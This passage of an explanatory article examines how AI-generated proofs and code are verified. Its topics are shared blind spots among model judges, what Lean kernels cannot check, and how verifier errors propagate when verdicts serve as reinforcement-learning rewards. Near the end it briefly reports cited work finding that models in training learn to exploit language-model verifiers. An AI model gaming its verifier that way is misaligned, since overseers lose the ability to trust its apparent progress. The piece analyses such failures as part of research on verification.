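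Moshkov and colleagues attribute the two extra points to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification". The panel's total would be too high on average even without a blind spot, because it uses the highest-scoring proof of each problem, and the top score among hundreds of proofs usually includes some luck. But luck in the panel's scores can't explain why a separate jury of models, which had no part in choosing the proofs, also arrived at about 32, so a shared blind spot is plausible. The evidence is only two points on two problems, and models and graders may give different amounts of credit for partial progress.

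The loop continued after the contest and produced a better solution to problem 6. The panel didn't accept it, and mathematicians the team consulted gave it 4 of 7 points. The loop made no further progress on problem 3.

Moshkov and colleagues also found that adding a second version of the model solved problems that the first could not, whereas doubling one version's attempts added little. Further training on the same base model was apparently enough to change which problems it failed. However, this result is about writing proofs, and they don't report how many errors each version missed as a judge.

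### What a proof checker can't check

*Lean* is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical proofs. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the faulty proof of problem 7 had been written in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the step about the Euler characteristic, because the theorem needed there requires a finiteness condition that the proof never establishes. The kernel is an independent critic by the earlier definition, since its chance of missing a wrong step doesn't depend on who made the mistake.

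Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. If Aletheia had written the 50 Erdős problems it misread in Lean as it understood them, correct proofs of the misread versions would have passed. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) lists several ways a file can pass without proving the intended claim. The theorem may assume its own conclusion, a definition may hide unproved steps, or a trivial object may be used to prove an existence claim.

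Such mistakes are common even when people write the statements. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main results of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand and reviewed each translation closely. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In 7 others, the translation was faithful but the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which it is false. For example, one theorem sets an upper limit that contains the factor log ℓ, which is zero when ℓ = 1, so the theorem would require a positive number to be at most zero.

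Models can therefore be good critics of formal statements, at least those that people wrote. The audit doesn't show how well a model would check its own translation. It also doesn't list which model found which mistake, so it can't show whether the second developer's model added anything.

Translations may be less faithful when a model writes them. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) compared seven successful machine translations with the original theorems and found that three didn't faithfully represent the original. One left a gap in the central definition, one covered only half of an equivalence, and one made the probabilities in the theorem trivial. Seven translations are too few to estimate the error rate reliably.

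In August 2026, OpenAI released ten proofs that one internal model had both found and written in Lean, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026). Lean's check makes an error in the reasoning extremely unlikely. But if the model had misunderstood a problem, it could have formalized the wrong statement, and Lean would not detect the mistake. People can guard against this with fairly little effort, because they only need to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof. *ProofVMM* (2026) gives the usual criteria for trusting such a proof, from matching a statement that people already trust to passing a check by a second, independent kernel.

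*LeanMarathon* (2026) has an AI reviewer compare the formal statement with the original theorem, including its assumptions and definitions, before the system tries to prove anything. The reviewer can't edit either one. This avoids wasted work on proving a mistranslated statement, but it again relies on an AI critic, which can misread the theorem in the same way the translator did.

Software tests have the same strength and weakness. For the database move, a script could report any tables on the old server that are missing from the new one. It would find the refunds problem even if nobody doubted the backup. But if the model writes the test, it may repeat the mistake of treating the backup file as complete, and compare the new server with that file. The two would match, so the test would pass.

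### When the verdict becomes the reward

In the cases so far, the model's approval only decided which work people saw, but developers also use such verdicts to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers each question several times, a verifier scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model therefore learns to repeat errors that the verifier misses.

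*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained both to write proofs and to find faults in them. A second check, called *meta-verification*, assesses whether the faults the verifier reports are real. The generator is rewarded partly for checking its own proof, which encourages it to repair faults before it finishes. As the generator improves, the developers use more computation on verification to label harder proofs without human graders, then train the verifier on these labels. The model performs strongly in mathematics competitions, so the method works there. But if every round of verification misses a fault, the faulty step would be labelled correct in the new training data.

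Moshkov and colleagues followed most of this reward design for Nemotron but dropped the part that rewards the generator's analysis of its own work. Their system, which used separate verification, still reached a gold medal, but they report no comparison with the full design.

The damage from wrong verdicts depends on whether the errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write short programs, and deliberately corrupted the test results used as its reward. They then scored the trained model using the true results. The table gives the best score during each training run.

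| Source of the reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
| True test results | 0.900 |
| All results for a question reversed, 10% of the time | 0.891 |
| All results for one program reversed, 10% of the time | 0.864 |
| Single test results reversed, 10% of the time | 0.854 |
| Verdicts of a model with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 |
| Verdicts of a model with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 |

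With all the results for a question reversed 20% of the time, the average score late in training was still within one point of the score with true results, although the margin of error allows a loss of nearly three points. The reason is simple. The training method scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If r is an answer's reward, its *advantage* is

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

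Reversing every result turns r into 1 − r, which changes the advantage A to −A. If this happens at random with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At p = 20%, this is 0.6A, so training moves more slowly but still in the right direction.

A blind spot doesn't average out this way. Suppose a model writes eight migration plans. Two are right, four wrongly assume that the backup is complete, and two contain slips. A verifier that shares the assumption approves the first six and rejects the two with slips. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each approved plan has an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected plan has −1.73. Training will reduce the slips, but it will encourage the assumption as strongly as the right plans. The verifier will give the same verdicts next time, so more training won't correct the error.

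Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. The trials with a model as verifier come closer to covering them, but each was run only once. The smaller verifier was also less accurate overall, so the fall to 0.704 can't be attributed to the pattern of its errors alone.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured how often a verifier misjudges several answers to the same question. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the answers, in 24,998 groups of eight, to mathematics questions, and the verifiers were simple programs that compare an answer with the answer key. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so by the formula for the effective number of votes, eight verdicts were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. A program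 that can't parse one way of writing a root will reject every answer in the group that uses it. Harder questions may also account for some of the correlation, and Xin doesn't separate the two causes.

High correlation within a group isn't necessarily harmful. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing a whole group's results at once did less damage than reversing results one by one. The important difference is whether the verifier repeats the same error each time a question comes up. The experiments drew new errors each time, whereas a program that misreads square roots will do so throughout training.

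Xin summarises an experiment by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which systematic errors could make training stall or collapse, and the outcome depended more on the pattern of the errors than on their number. Other work that Xin cites found that models in training learn to exploit verifiers that are themselves language models. The approval rate can therefore rise because the model is getting better at the task or because it is learning what the verifier misses, and distinguishing the two requires a check that is not used in training.
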